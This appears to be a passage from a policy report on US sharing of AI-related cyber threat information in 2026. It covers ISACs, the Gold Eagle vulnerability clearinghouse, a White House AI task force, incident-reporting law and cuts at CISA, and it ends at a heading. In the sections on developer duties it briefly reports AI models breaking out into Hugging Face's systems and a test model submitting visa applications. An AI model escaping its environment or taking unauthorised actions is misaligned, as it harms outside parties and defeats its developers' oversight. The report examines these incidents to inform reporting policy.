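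She is also considering threats other than cyberattacks. Companies and agencies have some established ways to exchange cyber threat information, but she says they have none for biological threats. Suppose an intelligence agency learns that a hostile government is trying to use an American AI model to modify a virus. The developer could search its logs for signs of this if it knew what to look for, but the agency's information is secret. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy has proposed something similar, a federal "fusion point" for information about AI risks, and Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology wants agencies to share intelligence with leading AI developers.

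The table applies the four questions from the background section to each option. The answers for the AI-ISAC and the fusion center are partly guesses, since neither exists.

| Question | Existing ISACs | AI-ISAC | Fusion center |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part? | Operators, and AI developers that choose to join | Mainly AI developers, with links to other ISACs | Agencies and leading AI developers |
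| What do they share? | Threat indicators and advice for one sector | Misuse of models and flaws in them | Intelligence about hostile groups, some of it secret |
| What protects them? | The 2015 Act and members' own rules | The same | Secrecy rules, and probably a new law |
| How could they show results? | Count the members that acted on a warning | Count warnings that other ISACs would have missed | Report in confidence to Congress |

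The fusion center would probably need a new law because the 2015 Act covers only threats to information systems. A user who asks a model how to make a biological virus more infectious is not attacking a computer, so a developer that reported the user could not rely on the Act. Agencies would also ask companies for private conversations about biology, many of them from legitimate scientists. Critics of the 2015 Act feared that the government would receive too much personal information, and their objection would be stronger for these conversations than it was for internet addresses.

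The existing centers look like the best choice for a water utility. The utility may already belong to one, and the staff there know which warnings matter to a plant with three operators and an old pump controller. An AI-ISAC would be useful mainly as a place for AI developers to compare what they see and share what is relevant with the other centers. If it warned utilities directly, it would duplicate work that the IT-ISAC rightly says others already do. A fusion center could not replace the existing centers or an AI-ISAC, because it would serve a different purpose and few of its secrets would reach the utility.

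### Should AI become a critical infrastructure sector?

On August 20, 2026, the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed making AI a critical infrastructure sector, with CISA as its lead agency (Johnson, 2026, *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*). The sector would include organizations and facilities whose primary purpose is to develop, train, deploy or run AI systems. It would extend from models and their weights (the numbers a model learns in training) to data centers and chips.

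Terrence Kelly and Jessica Maksimov argue in their report that many services now depend on a few models, so one attack could spread across several sectors. Maksimov prefers CISA because it already leads other sectors and can coordinate across departments. Physical attacks can also disrupt several sectors at once. Iran attacked two Amazon data centers in the Middle East in March 2026, and Montgomery testified that the second strike left millions of people in Dubai and Abu Dhabi without transportation, food delivery and financial services.

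Matt Hayden, a former DHS official, told Johnson that the government offers designated sectors real-time threat intelligence, help in responding to incidents and keeping services running, and security software, often for free. Designation also affects which industries agencies help first when resources are short. A company the size of Google has little need for free software but could use the intelligence, while a small data center operator might want all of these benefits.

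The proposal's main practical effect on information sharing would be to make one agency responsible for the relationship with AI companies. Designation would not in itself determine what AI developers have to report, since the US government relies mostly on voluntary cooperation in the existing sectors too. AI companies also do not need designation to meet operators and agencies in private, because CISA could already give them an industry council under ANCHOR-CI.

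Choosing that agency could be the hardest part. Hayden predicted a turf war, because the Commerce and Treasury departments have taken prominent roles in AI security under President Trump. CISA is also short of staff. Montgomery cited the agency's own assessment that 40 percent of positions in key mission areas were vacant. Without more staff, CISA would probably give less attention to the sectors it already leads if it took on a new one.

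Hayden also noted that the space and cloud industries have made similar arguments for sectors of their own. He expects the leading AI models to count as critical infrastructure one day, but thinks this could happen within an existing sector such as information technology. Data centers already fall partly under that sector and partly under communications. If a data center trained models in one hall and stored hospital records in the next, a separate AI sector would make it unclear which agency its owner should call after a break-in.

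## Gold Eagle, the US clearinghouse for flaws found by AI

While agencies were still planning the AI-ISAC, the Trump administration set up Gold Eagle, a US government clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, in six weeks. It takes in reports, checks and ranks them, and passes them to people who can fix the flaws. President Trump ordered it on June 2, 2026, when AI models were finding flaws faster than software makers could deal with them, and the White House announced its launch on July 14. The government has explained roughly how reports enter the system but has said much less about how warnings reach operators. Searches of news coverage through early December 2026 found no figures on how many flaws it has handled.

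### What the executive order requires

Trump created the clearinghouse in section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury secretary 30 days to form it and set these tasks:

- coordinate scanning for software vulnerabilities, so that organizations do not repeat one another's work
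- discover vulnerabilities and validate them, which means confirming that they are real
- coordinate repairs and the distribution of patches, and decide which come first

Traditional coordinators mostly wait for reports, but this clearinghouse must also look for flaws itself. It covers only software flaws, so a chlorine-dosing model that drifts without an attacker falls outside its remit.

The Treasury secretary had to consult CISA, the national cyber director (the president's adviser on cybersecurity) and the Defense Department's National Security Agency (NSA). AI companies and operators take part voluntarily. The order does not require anyone to report or fix flaws.

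Trump gave the clearinghouse no new money. He told the White House budget office to check whether existing grants could support developers of AI tools that find vulnerabilities, but those tools would produce more reports for the same number of people to read. He separately told CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including advanced AI models where appropriate. That help could matter more than the clearinghouse to a small utility that has nobody to install a patch.

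### The launch under the Treasury

The White House (2026) said in its July announcement that Gold Eagle had already begun taking in and ranking flaws from several industries, using the government's existing powers and resources. It did not name any participating companies or give the number of reports.

On a press call, a senior White House official said that engineers from industry and government would sort, rank and fix flaws together, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. Staff were still building a way to send out details of flaws without leaks. CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* reported that the clearinghouse would also use commercial AI models, including Anthropic's Mythos, to look for flaws.

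Accounts differ on who manages Gold Eagle. CyberScoop named the Treasury. A day after the launch, SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reported that the administration had not specified which agency would oversee daily operations. In September, *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Wiley, described the Treasury, CISA and the Defense Department as joint managers. It is still not publicly clear who decides whether a bank's report is urgent.

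Few participants are known by name. Cybersecurity Dive reported that Anthropic has said it would take part. WaterISAC, the water sector's information-sharing center, says in *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Clearinghouse for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) that it is involved and will pass useful information on to its members. Small water utilities can therefore benefit without joining Gold Eagle themselves, because WaterISAC's staff can pick out the few flaws that affect water equipment. Utilities that want to take part directly can apply by email.

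The clearinghouse's reporting platform is VINCE, the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment, which has been in service since 2020, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), a law firm's briefing. Some launch coverage mistakenly called it VINTS and described it as new. VINCE was built and is run by CERT/CC, a part of Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute that has coordinated the disclosure of flaws since 1988. CISA already used VINCE for its own disclosure program. Gold Eagle therefore contacts software makers through established procedures, and the new part is the automated system that sorts reports beforehand.

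### One report, step by step

Suppose a bank uses an AI model to scan an open-source library that unpacks compressed files, and finds that a specially made file can give an attacker control of any program that uses the library. Volunteers maintain the library, and a manufacturer has built it into pump controllers. The public documents describe only part of what would happen to the bank's report.

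1. The bank submits its report. At the launch, Cybersecurity Dive described VINCE as the entrance, open to anyone. In August CISA described a different arrangement, which Jamison (2026), in *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, summarized: Gold Eagle screens AI-enabled reports first, and those that qualify open a case in VINCE. CISA tells people with traditional reports to keep using VINCE directly. The government has not explained which route to take when a person and an AI model find a flaw together, or who qualifies to join the clearinghouse.
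2. Gold Eagle removes duplicates. Two hospitals may have reported the same flaw in different words, one of them as a crash in its records software. The system has to recognize that all three reports have the same cause. The government has not explained how it matches reports, or whether the hospitals would hear that theirs had been merged with the bank's.
3. Gold Eagle validates the flaw. Someone, or an AI model, has to build the malicious file and check that it works. The government has not explained whether a person reviews rejected reports.
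4. The flaw gets a rank. CERT/CC and CISA already share a method called Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, which replaces a numerical score with questions such as whether attackers are already using the flaw. The government has not explained whether Gold Eagle uses this method, or how it weighs a bank's needs against a water plant's.
5. CERT/CC contacts the volunteers. VINCE lets the reporter, the software makers and the coordinators discuss a case in one place, and it accepts anonymous reports, according to CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process*. If a software maker does not respond, CISA may publish the flaw 45 days after first trying to reach it, under CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program*. The clock starts at first contact, so weeks spent in Gold Eagle's queue would not count. The government has not set a public limit on that wait.
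6. The volunteers write a patch, perhaps with help from the clearinghouse's engineers. The government has not explained how many engineers there are, who employs them or who tests their work. Gold Eagle cannot order anyone to fix a flaw.
7. Operators find out. The controller's manufacturer can mark its product as affected, and CERT/CC's *For Vendors* encourages this even for products that the maker no longer supports, which helps plants with old equipment. The government has not explained whether the leak-safe distribution system is finished, who would receive early warnings or whether an ISAC could forward them.

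The last step may be the hardest, because a water utility probably does not know that its controllers contain the library. Many commercial products rely on open-source code without documenting it. After the 2021 flaw in Log4j, an open-source logging tool, CISA, companies and others spent months finding and fixing the affected software, according to CyberScoop.

The NSA, which has a role in Gold Eagle, both protects US systems and spies on foreign ones. When US agencies learn of an undisclosed flaw, they sometimes decide jointly whether to disclose it or keep it for intelligence work. CISA exempts flaws reported to its disclosure program from that process, but the government has not said whether the exemption also covers flaws that Gold Eagle finds through its own scanning.

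### When the backlog grows without limit

Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and has long worked on vulnerability disclosure, told Cybersecurity Dive in August that CERT/CC lacks the money for enough analysts to handle a program of this size. Without more funding, reports could wait weeks or months for review. Paul Ruggiero of the Software Engineering Institute offered a partial answer, saying that automation and AI will analyze and rank reports before they reach CERT/CC.

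Whether that is enough depends on a few numbers, none of them public, so the ones here are invented. Suppose ten analysts each have 30 hours a week for reports, or 300 hours in total, and a report takes three hours. They can deal with 100 reports a week. The backlog changes each week by this amount:

reports received × (1 − share removed automatically) − (analyst hours ÷ hours per report)

If the result stays above zero, the backlog grows without limit. The table assumes that 400 reports arrive each week, that half are duplicates, and that 40 percent of the rest don't describe a real flaw. Each row adds another kind of automation.

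| Automatic help | Reports left for analysts each week | Analyst hours needed | Weekly growth in backlog | Backlog after a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 1,200 | 300 | 15,600 |
| Removes duplicates | 200 | 600 | 100 | 5,200 |
| Also removes false reports | 120 | 360 | 20 | 1,040 |
| Also cuts the work per report to two hours | 120 | 240 | None | None |

Removing duplicates cuts the backlog's growth by two-thirds, but it still grows without limit. After a year, analysts would take another year to reach a new report. The backlog stops growing only in the last row, where AI preparation saves the analyst an hour per case.

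That margin would not last long. If AI tools doubled the number of reports to 800 a week, 240 would get past the filters. The analysts could handle only 150 of those, so the backlog would grow by 90 a week.

Filters also make mistakes. If the filter for false reports wrongly rejected one in twenty of the 120 real flaws, it would discard six a week, or more than 300 a year.

Dan Lorenc, chief executive of the software security company Chainguard, considers worries about validation "probably a bit outdated". Organizations have become much better at separating real flaws from AI-generated nonsense before they report anything. This helps maintainers but does not necessarily shorten the queue. If all 200 reports left after removing duplicates were real, the analysts would need 400 hours a week even at two hours each, and the backlog would grow by 50 reports a week. To stop that growth, better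 evidence from the people reporting would have to cut the work to an hour and a half per report.

A growing backlog is tolerable if it consists of minor flaws. If one report in ten is urgent and the software correctly identifies the urgent ones, analysts can deal with them the same week and leave the rest. Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, called for "ruthless prioritization" at a security conference in August. But the reports have to be ranked repeatedly, because a minor flaw becomes urgent once attackers start using it.

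Faster sorting can also just move the backlog to the people who write patches. A volunteer with time for one fix a week cannot keep up with three reports a week, however well the clearinghouse has checked them. Luta Security compared a disclosure program without the capacity to process reports to "an organism without a digestive system". The unfixed flaws from Mythos suggest that fixing was already the slower step, so the engineers the White House promised may help more than better sorting would.

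### What a delay costs

The security company Mandiant reported in March 2026 that attackers had a working exploit an average of seven days before the software's maker had a patch, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

Plants are exposed for longer. In the earlier pump controller example, 21 days passed between the patch and the planned shutdown, and adding Mandiant's average of seven days gives 28 days of exposure. Exposure would have risen to 42 days if the flaw report had spent two extra weeks in a queue before reaching the maintainer, or fallen to 23 if a clearinghouse had saved five days.

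A utility can also learn from a clear notice how to protect itself while it waits. Lorenc says that telling people about a flaw and what they can do about it is "a really important role for the government".

A few flaws that attackers exploited secretly for months can raise Mandiant's average considerably, so it does not describe a typical flaw. Many of the flaws that AI finds may never be exploited. For those, waiting creates a risk that someone else will find them. If attackers had a 1 percent chance each week of finding any given flaw in the queue, they would find about ten of the 1,040 real flaws in the table's third row each week.

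Nick Reese, a former technology policy director at the Department of Homeland Security, says patching has to become much faster, although the suspected link between hurried patching and the November outages is a reason for caution.

### One store of unpatched flaws

Attackers could also steal the reports of serious flaws that the clearinghouse collects. Moussouris called such a collection "a juicy target for adversaries", who would otherwise have to break into more than a thousand separate projects and companies.

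The government's recent security record gives some grounds for concern. Bloomberg's *Trio of Hacks at Treasury Exposes Pattern That Has Banks Nervous* (2025) reported that by June 2025 the Treasury had suffered three major hacks in five years and lost many of its cybersecurity leaders. Bracken's *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* (2026) reported that an intruder got into part of the systems of the Treasury's financial crimes bureau in November 2026, and that the CIA and FBI also suffered breaches. None of this shows that Gold Eagle itself is insecure. The Software Engineering Institute hosts VINCE, and the government has not said where Gold Eagle keeps reports before they reach VINCE.

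Officials have answered only part of the objection. Their planned distribution system should reduce leaks by recipients but would not stop someone from breaking into the store. A better reply is that such stores already exist. CERT/CC has handled unpatched flaws for decades, and any AI developer that scans other people's software at scale collects them too.

The added danger depends on how many flaws Gold Eagle holds at once, which is roughly the number arriving each week multiplied by the weeks each takes to fix. If 120 real flaws arrived each week, it would hold about 480 if fixes took four weeks and 1,440 if they took twelve. Gold Eagle could become a less valuable target by getting flaws fixed sooner and storing working demonstrations of them separately from the reports.

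### Why the Treasury?

Alex Stamos, chief security officer of Corridor, a company that secures AI-written code, told Cybersecurity Dive that Congress had already given this job to CISA. He wants the government to restaff the agency and rebuild its relationships with companies. Moussouris objects to the Treasury's role. She said researchers and software makers have spent decades learning to trust CERT/CC and have worked with CISA, while the Treasury "has neither the coordination mission nor those relationships".

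The Treasury's best argument for its role in the clearinghouse is that large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos, and the department already works closely with them. CISA also helps run the clearinghouse, and CERT/CC still handles disclosure cases in VINCE, so a volunteer maintainer may never deal with the Treasury.

That only partly answers the objection. Whoever manages the clearinghouse influences which flaws get priority and which companies join. A department that knows banking well may rank a flaw in payment software correctly but underestimate one in a pump controller. However, Stamos's alternative would take time because CISA has lost many of the people who did this work.

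The Treasury also depends on the Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded research center sponsored by the Defense Department. K&L Gates notes that such centers can work for other agencies only under limited conditions. Because these centers must stay independent and generally may not compete with private industry, a software maker can give the institute details that it would not want a rival to see.

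### What a government clearinghouse can add

Stamos sees "no need for the government to step in here" because he thinks the private sector is already doing the job well. IBM and Red Hat have launched a coordination project called Lightwell, the Linux Foundation has Akrites, and Chainguard has Athena. Noah Ringler, who formerly led AI policy at the Department of Homeland Security, also questioned the need for a separate clearinghouse and suggested giving existing ones more resources.

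Lorenc partly supports the government's role, even though his company runs one of the private projects. He expects most people to report flaws first to whoever maintains the software, and to turn to Gold Eagle when a flaw "needs national coordination". In the bank's case, the volunteers could fix the library without government help, but they have no list of the factories, hospitals and utilities that use it. CISA and the ISACs can reach many of these. US agencies may also know that a foreign group has been looking for flaws in this kind of software, which the volunteers could not know.

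Bob Costello, CISA's former chief information officer, expects smaller operators such as local governments to benefit most from Gold Eagle, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*. CISA says the clearinghouse supplements private efforts.

The government has a weaker case on scanning. Moussouris pointed out that coordination "only works on the people inside the tent", and that researchers around the world will keep scanning whatever they like. She thinks it is more realistic to stop federal agencies from duplicating one another's scans. White House officials want to avoid wasting resources, and coordinating only a few large participants could prevent some of that waste. If five banks planned to scan the same library, four could scan other software instead.

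Some duplication is useful, though. If two AI models each find 60 percent of the flaws in a library, and their misses are unrelated, together they find 84 percent. Canceling the second scan would save money but leave more flaws for attackers, so the clearinghouse should probably order a second scan by a different model for the most important software.

Despite her criticisms, Moussouris said that checking reports, removing duplicates and sending fixes to everyone affected would bring "real value if it is executed well". She advised choosing a limited set of software and building up capacity deliberately.

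### Whether companies can report safely

Gold Eagle relies on the 2015 Act to protect companies that report flaws. A senior official said at the launch that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without renewal of the Act. The Act's current extension expires on December 11.

K&L Gates warns companies that, even while the Act is in force, a report sent through a university's platform may not count as using the official Homeland Security process, which is generally required for immunity. The firm suggests that companies also consider a separate federal program that protects information about critical infrastructure from public release and regulatory use.

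A cybersecurity lawyer warned that reporting flaws to Gold Eagle could expose a bank to regulators or lawsuits (Pape, 2026, *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*). A bank risks little by reporting a weakness in a volunteer's software library, but a report about its own online banking system is evidence that it knew about the problem on a particular date. The Treasury's leadership of Gold Eagle may add to the worry, because the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, one of the main bank regulators, is a Treasury bureau. The 2015 Act restricts how regulators may use shared indicators, but only if the report qualifies for its protection.

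Shane Barney, the security chief of Keeper Security, wants Congress to strengthen protection for companies that report their own flaws. He told GovCIO Media & Research that companies may otherwise hesitate to report them, particularly when no fix exists yet. The clearinghouse most needs early reports of those unfixed flaws.

Independent researchers rely on a Justice Department policy rather than a law for protection. Since 2022, the department's policy has been not to prosecute good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. Any administration can change that policy, and software makers can still sue and states can still prosecute.

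### Results so far

Searches through early December 2026 found no public count of Gold Eagle's participants, of the reports it has processed or of the patches it has helped produce, and no example of a flaw fixed sooner because of it. The White House's statement that intake had begun in July remains the main public evidence of activity. A month after the launch, Cybersecurity Dive reported that it was still unclear how much value the program would create.

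Five months is a short time for a program of this kind. Officials have good reason to keep unpatched flaws secret, but they could publish totals without identifying any of the flaws. Moussouris urged the government to record a baseline at the start, "or nobody will ever know if this helped".

Useful measures of whether Gold Eagle works would include the typical time from a report to the maintainer's first notice, the share of validated flaws that have a patch, and the time operators take to install it. CERT/CC handled disclosure cases through VINCE for years before Gold Eagle, so its records could supply a baseline for the first two. Operators would have to supply the third, perhaps through their ISACs. The number of reports would be a poor measure by itself, because it would rise as AI scanning spreads whether or not Gold Eagle worked.

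## The White House AI task force and the reporting of attacks

Gold Eagle deals with flaws in software, but operators also need to hear about attacks already under way. In October 2026 President Trump created a White House task force on AI, which has since discussed how to get operators to report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences. By early December the task force had agreed on deadlines with AI developers but had announced no reporting rule or new legal protection for operators.

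### Who runs the task force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force in a social media post on October 4. It coordinates federal AI policy and the government's dealings with AI companies, infrastructure operators, consumers, public interest groups and religious organizations, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*. Security is only part of its job, because it also has to keep the United States ahead in AI.

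Four officials lead the task force and report directly to Trump and his chief of staff:

- Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, is the chair.
- Emil Michael, the Defense Department's head of technology, is a vice chair.
- Andrew Ferguson also heads the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law.
- Scott Kupor also runs the government's personnel office.

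The task force also includes Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026).

The task force's charter gives it 120 days from October 15, or until February 12, 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. According to EconoTimes, Clayton said that members had set up three subcommittees, which cover work with private infrastructure operators, incident reporting and response, and law enforcement. One break-in could easily involve all three. After an attack on a bank, investigators may want to keep the attacker's address quiet while they build a case, but other banks need it at once, so somebody will have to decide which need comes first.

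The public record shows three gatherings so far:

| Date | Main subjects | Decisions announced |
|---|---|---|
| October 15 | The task force's own work and the risks of AI | Adopted the charter and agreed to commission a report on AI risks |
| November 12 | Operators' reports of AI-powered attacks; standards for AI developers | None |
| December 3, with AI company leaders | The companies' safety commitments | Deadlines for four goals |

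The President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology will write the risk report. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) lists the report's three areas as cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of AI models.

### What operators are afraid of

The November 12 discussion concerned sectors such as banking, energy and emergency services, according to an administration spokesperson cited in Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026). The spokesperson described options for encouraging operators, whose legal worries differ, to report attacks, but did not name a preferred option.

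Under a federal rule from 2022, a bank already has to report serious incidents to its main regulator within 36 hours. Since the regulator will hear of a major break-in anyway, the bank's lawyers worry more about what happens to any further details it shares. If the bank tells other banks that the intruder spent three weeks in its network, customers who sue over stolen data would want to use that message as evidence.

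Large electricity companies must follow security standards for the grid. A company that describes how an intruder got in may reveal that it violated those standards, which can lead to a fine.

A county-run 911 center probably does not qualify for immunity under the 2015 Act. The Act gives immunity to private entities, and it counts a local government as one only when that government provides utility services such as power, gas or water. Other laws may still limit lawsuits against the center.

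AI can also make an attack more embarrassing to report. If an attacker got into a bank's systems by tricking an AI agent the bank had installed, an honest bank would have to tell regulators that it gave the agent too much access.

The task force cannot solve all of this itself, because immunity from private lawsuits requires an act of Congress. On November 23, Newsroom America listed an update by a program at the think tank CSIS on task force recommendations about liability for cyberattacks.

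### Voluntary reports with more protection

One answer is to keep reporting voluntary and make it safer for operators. They could then report an attack before they know how serious it is, and could also report failed attempts. If a power company blocks an AI agent at the login page, it has suffered no damage, and most compulsory schemes would not require it to report the attempt. But its records could help the next company the attacker targets.

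The 2015 Act already protects the sharing of threat indicators. Constantin (2026), in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*, expects that if the Act lapses, "the lawyers get a veto over the threat feeds". But even a permanent renewal would not cover much of what an operator knows about an attack, such as which alarms went unanswered. Congress could extend the protection to a full account of the incident.

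If reporting an attack protected a bank from every lawsuit, a bank with terrible security would file a report and its customers would lose their claims. A narrower rule would stop customers from using the report in court but let them sue on the basis of the bank's own logs. The bank could then report without adding to its liability, but would still be liable for careless security.

In aviation, for example, American pilots can report their own mistakes to a NASA program that removes their names. If a pilot broke a rule by accident and reports it within ten days, the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty. Pilots trust the program partly because NASA has no power to punish them. It is harder for the AI task force to promise companies that they won't be punished for what they report, because one of its leaders runs the FTC, which sues companies over poor data security. The FTC has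 authority over many of the companies that might report, though not over banks.

### Compulsory reports under the 2022 law

Congress has already passed a law, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, that would require covered operators to report a substantial incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it has happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. The requirement would apply whether or not the attacker used AI. European countries have comparable requirements in force.

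The American reporting duty starts only once CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024 and estimated that it would cover about 316,000 organizations. The law required a final version by October 2025, but CISA missed that deadline and set a new target of May 2026. The rule was still not in effect when Nick Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology testified on December 2, 2026. By then, the main federal reporting duty for operators had been law for more than four years, and no operator had yet been required to report under it.

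The proposal would require water systems serving more than 3,300 people and emergency services covering at least 50,000 to report attacks. Many of the small utilities that AI may have made more attractive to criminals would not have to report.

The law also offers much of the protection that the task force has been discussing. Courts must dismiss a lawsuit based solely on the filing of a report, and nobody can use the report as evidence. Regulators generally may not use it to take action against the company. These protections also cover voluntary reports made under the law, and they apply to public bodies as well as private companies, so they would help the county's 911 center.

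Protection and compulsion work better together. An operator that cares only about money will obey a reporting rule if:

chance of discovery × cost of being discovered > cost of reporting

In the earlier example of the silent utility, reporting a break-in cost $200,000 without liability protection and $50,000 with it. Suppose the utility believes the government would have a 10 percent chance of discovering a hidden break-in. The utility would then have a financial reason to report only if discovery would cost it more than $2 million without protection, or more than $500,000 with it.

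The 2022 law sets no fine for failing to report an incident. CISA can ask a company for information and then issue a subpoena, which the Justice Department can enforce in court. CISA may pass what it learns from a subpoena to prosecutors or regulators, so a company that hides an incident risks losing the protection that reporting would have given it. CISA cannot use these powers against state and local governments, which run many of the country's emergency services.

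Mandatory reporting would also produce better figures on AI's role in attacks. Officials could ask every operator about the same signs of AI use, such as an intruder who rewrites a failed request almost instantly, and track whether the share of attacks with those signs was rising. The answers would be imperfect because victims often cannot tell what tools an attacker used.

A 72-hour reporting deadline is slow for stopping an attack in progress. In the invented pump controller case, the utility disconnected remote access on day 2, before a mandatory report would have been due.

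### Duties on AI developers

The government could also require reports from the companies whose models attackers use. Michael is responsible for the reporting system for AI developers, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The system is meant to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safety rules). On November 12, Michael described progress on national standards for reporting safety incidents and sharing cybersecurity information, but he did not announce a finished standard.

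The events of 2026 are a good argument for such a duty. A company that has just lost control of its own model has strong reasons to keep quiet. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI and other companies disclosed a series of similar breakouts. Reuters reports that they often did so weeks or months later, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them.

The 2022 law would not clearly close that gap, because it requires the organization that suffers an incident to report it. Hugging Face might have had to report the break-in, if the final rule covered it, while OpenAI might have had to report only the damage to its own systems.

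The task force's leaders told AI companies in October that they would not tolerate late notification, "inadequate corrective action" or companies that refused to take responsibility. But Stan reports that attendees at the October 15 meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules, so it is unclear what would happen to a company that reported late. The task force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

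Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, want the administration to go further. In an October letter, they urged it to make federal safety standards and independent testing mandatory (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*). They also called for more rigorous tests of whether models can escape a closed test environment. Such tests could prevent some incidents that a reporting rule would only record.

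A California law that took effect in January 2026 already requires developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days. Most of the incidents the law lists involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, so a break-in that exposed only data might not count.

A federal duty to report attacks would also need a threshold. Users constantly try to jailbreak models, and collecting every attempt would make it hard to find the few that matter to a power company. One possible threshold is a jailbreak that produces working attack code for industrial equipment. Even a well-written rule would miss attackers who download an open model and run it privately.

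To compare the three answers, suppose an attacker uses an AI agent against a county's ambulance dispatch system. The agent starts scanning the network on day 1 and gets in on day 3. Staff notice on day 4.

| Answer | When others could get a warning | What could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary reports with protection | Day 4, if the county decides to report | Its lawyers object, or its staff are too busy |
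| Compulsory reports by operators | Between day 4 and day 7 | The incident is not serious enough, or the county is too small |
| Duty on AI developers | Day 1 at the earliest | The developer does not notice, or the attacker runs a downloaded model |

The government can use more than one of these approaches. The developer's report could come first, but only the county knows whether ambulances were delayed. Finishing the rule under the 2022 law looks like the most useful next step, because Congress has already passed the law, which combines a duty to report with protection for those who do. A narrow reporting duty on developers would then cover the incidents that victims cannot see or explain. Voluntary reports would still matter for failed attacks and for utilities below the rule's size limits.

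### What AI companies have promised

Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026, five days before he announced the task force. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although both sell access to AI models that many operators use.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Trump has called it "morally binding". The White House was considering whether to give it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, but the accord remains nonbinding.

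On December 3 the task force's chairs and company leaders agreed to set deadlines for four of the Accord's central goals, as Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) noted. Reuters reported these dates:

- **December 31, 2026:** The companies are to have internal safety teams and to have hired outside auditors.
- **January 31, 2027:** Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due.

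These commitments could improve information sharing indirectly. A company with an internal safety team is more likely to notice that a test model has reached somebody else's network, and the victim has someone to call. An outside auditor might ask why the company waited six weeks to tell anyone. But an auditor normally reports to the company that hired it, so a water utility would hear about the problem only if the company or the government passed it on.

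The standards due in January could settle some of this if they included a time limit for notifying victims. Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, run the working group on the Accord, while Michael is responsible for the reporting system. The two efforts need to use the same definition of an incident, because otherwise a company could satisfy its auditor without telling the government anything.

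### Why CISA's absence matters

The task force's leaders include no one from CISA, the agency that operators have dealt with for years. The day after Trump's announcement, Geller noted in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (2026) that CISA was absent from the project. A month later, experts interviewed for Geller's *As the White House touts its AI task force* (2026) warned that without CISA, the group could have trouble working with operators on AI security.

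The 2015 Act adds a legal concern to their warning. Its immunity for sending indicators to the government generally depends on using the Homeland Security process, which CISA runs. The Act lets the president designate a second agency to receive indicators, but not the Defense Department, where Michael is an official. If companies sent reports straight to his department, they might lose the protection the task force wants to strengthen. He could avoid this problem by having the reports go through CISA.

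CISA has less capacity for such work than it did two years ago. Public accounts give these figures:

| What changed | Reported figure |
|---|---|
| Staff | Down by about a third since Trump took office; more than a thousand people have left |
| Senior career officials | Nearly all forced out |
| Overall budget | White House proposal to cut a further $700 million |
| National Risk Management Center, which studies risks across sectors | Proposed cut of 73 percent |

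In June 2026, the Brennan Center, a policy institute at New York University, reported the loss of senior officials and the proposed $700 million cut. Cybersecurity Dive counted the departures and noted that they included AI security experts. The figure for the risk center comes from Karpf's *Who's Minding the Store?*. The budget cuts are proposals, and Congress decides how much the agency gets.

ASIS's *CISA’s Effectiveness Erodes* cites an account that CISA's regions were struggling after losing the employees who had built trust with companies. An industry source told Axios for *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) that the cuts had made it harder for companies to know whom to share threat intelligence with, a problem that legal protection does not solve.

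CISA has also cut back its help to operators (McKay, 2026, *Who’s Going to Protect America’s Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?*). It has had no Senate-confirmed director since Trump returned to office. His nominee, Michael LoSapio, the chief information security officer of the software company Palantir, avoided questions about the agency's budget, staffing and priorities before a Senate committee on November 19 (Geller, 2026, *Trump’s CISA director pick ducks questions about budget, staffing, priorities*).

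The compulsory reporting rule would add to CISA's work. If only 1% of the 316,000 organizations covered by the proposed rule reported an incident each year, the agency would receive about 3,160 reports, or 12 every working day. For each report, CISA could have to call the organization back, compare the incident with other cases and warn other operators.

### The case for the White House

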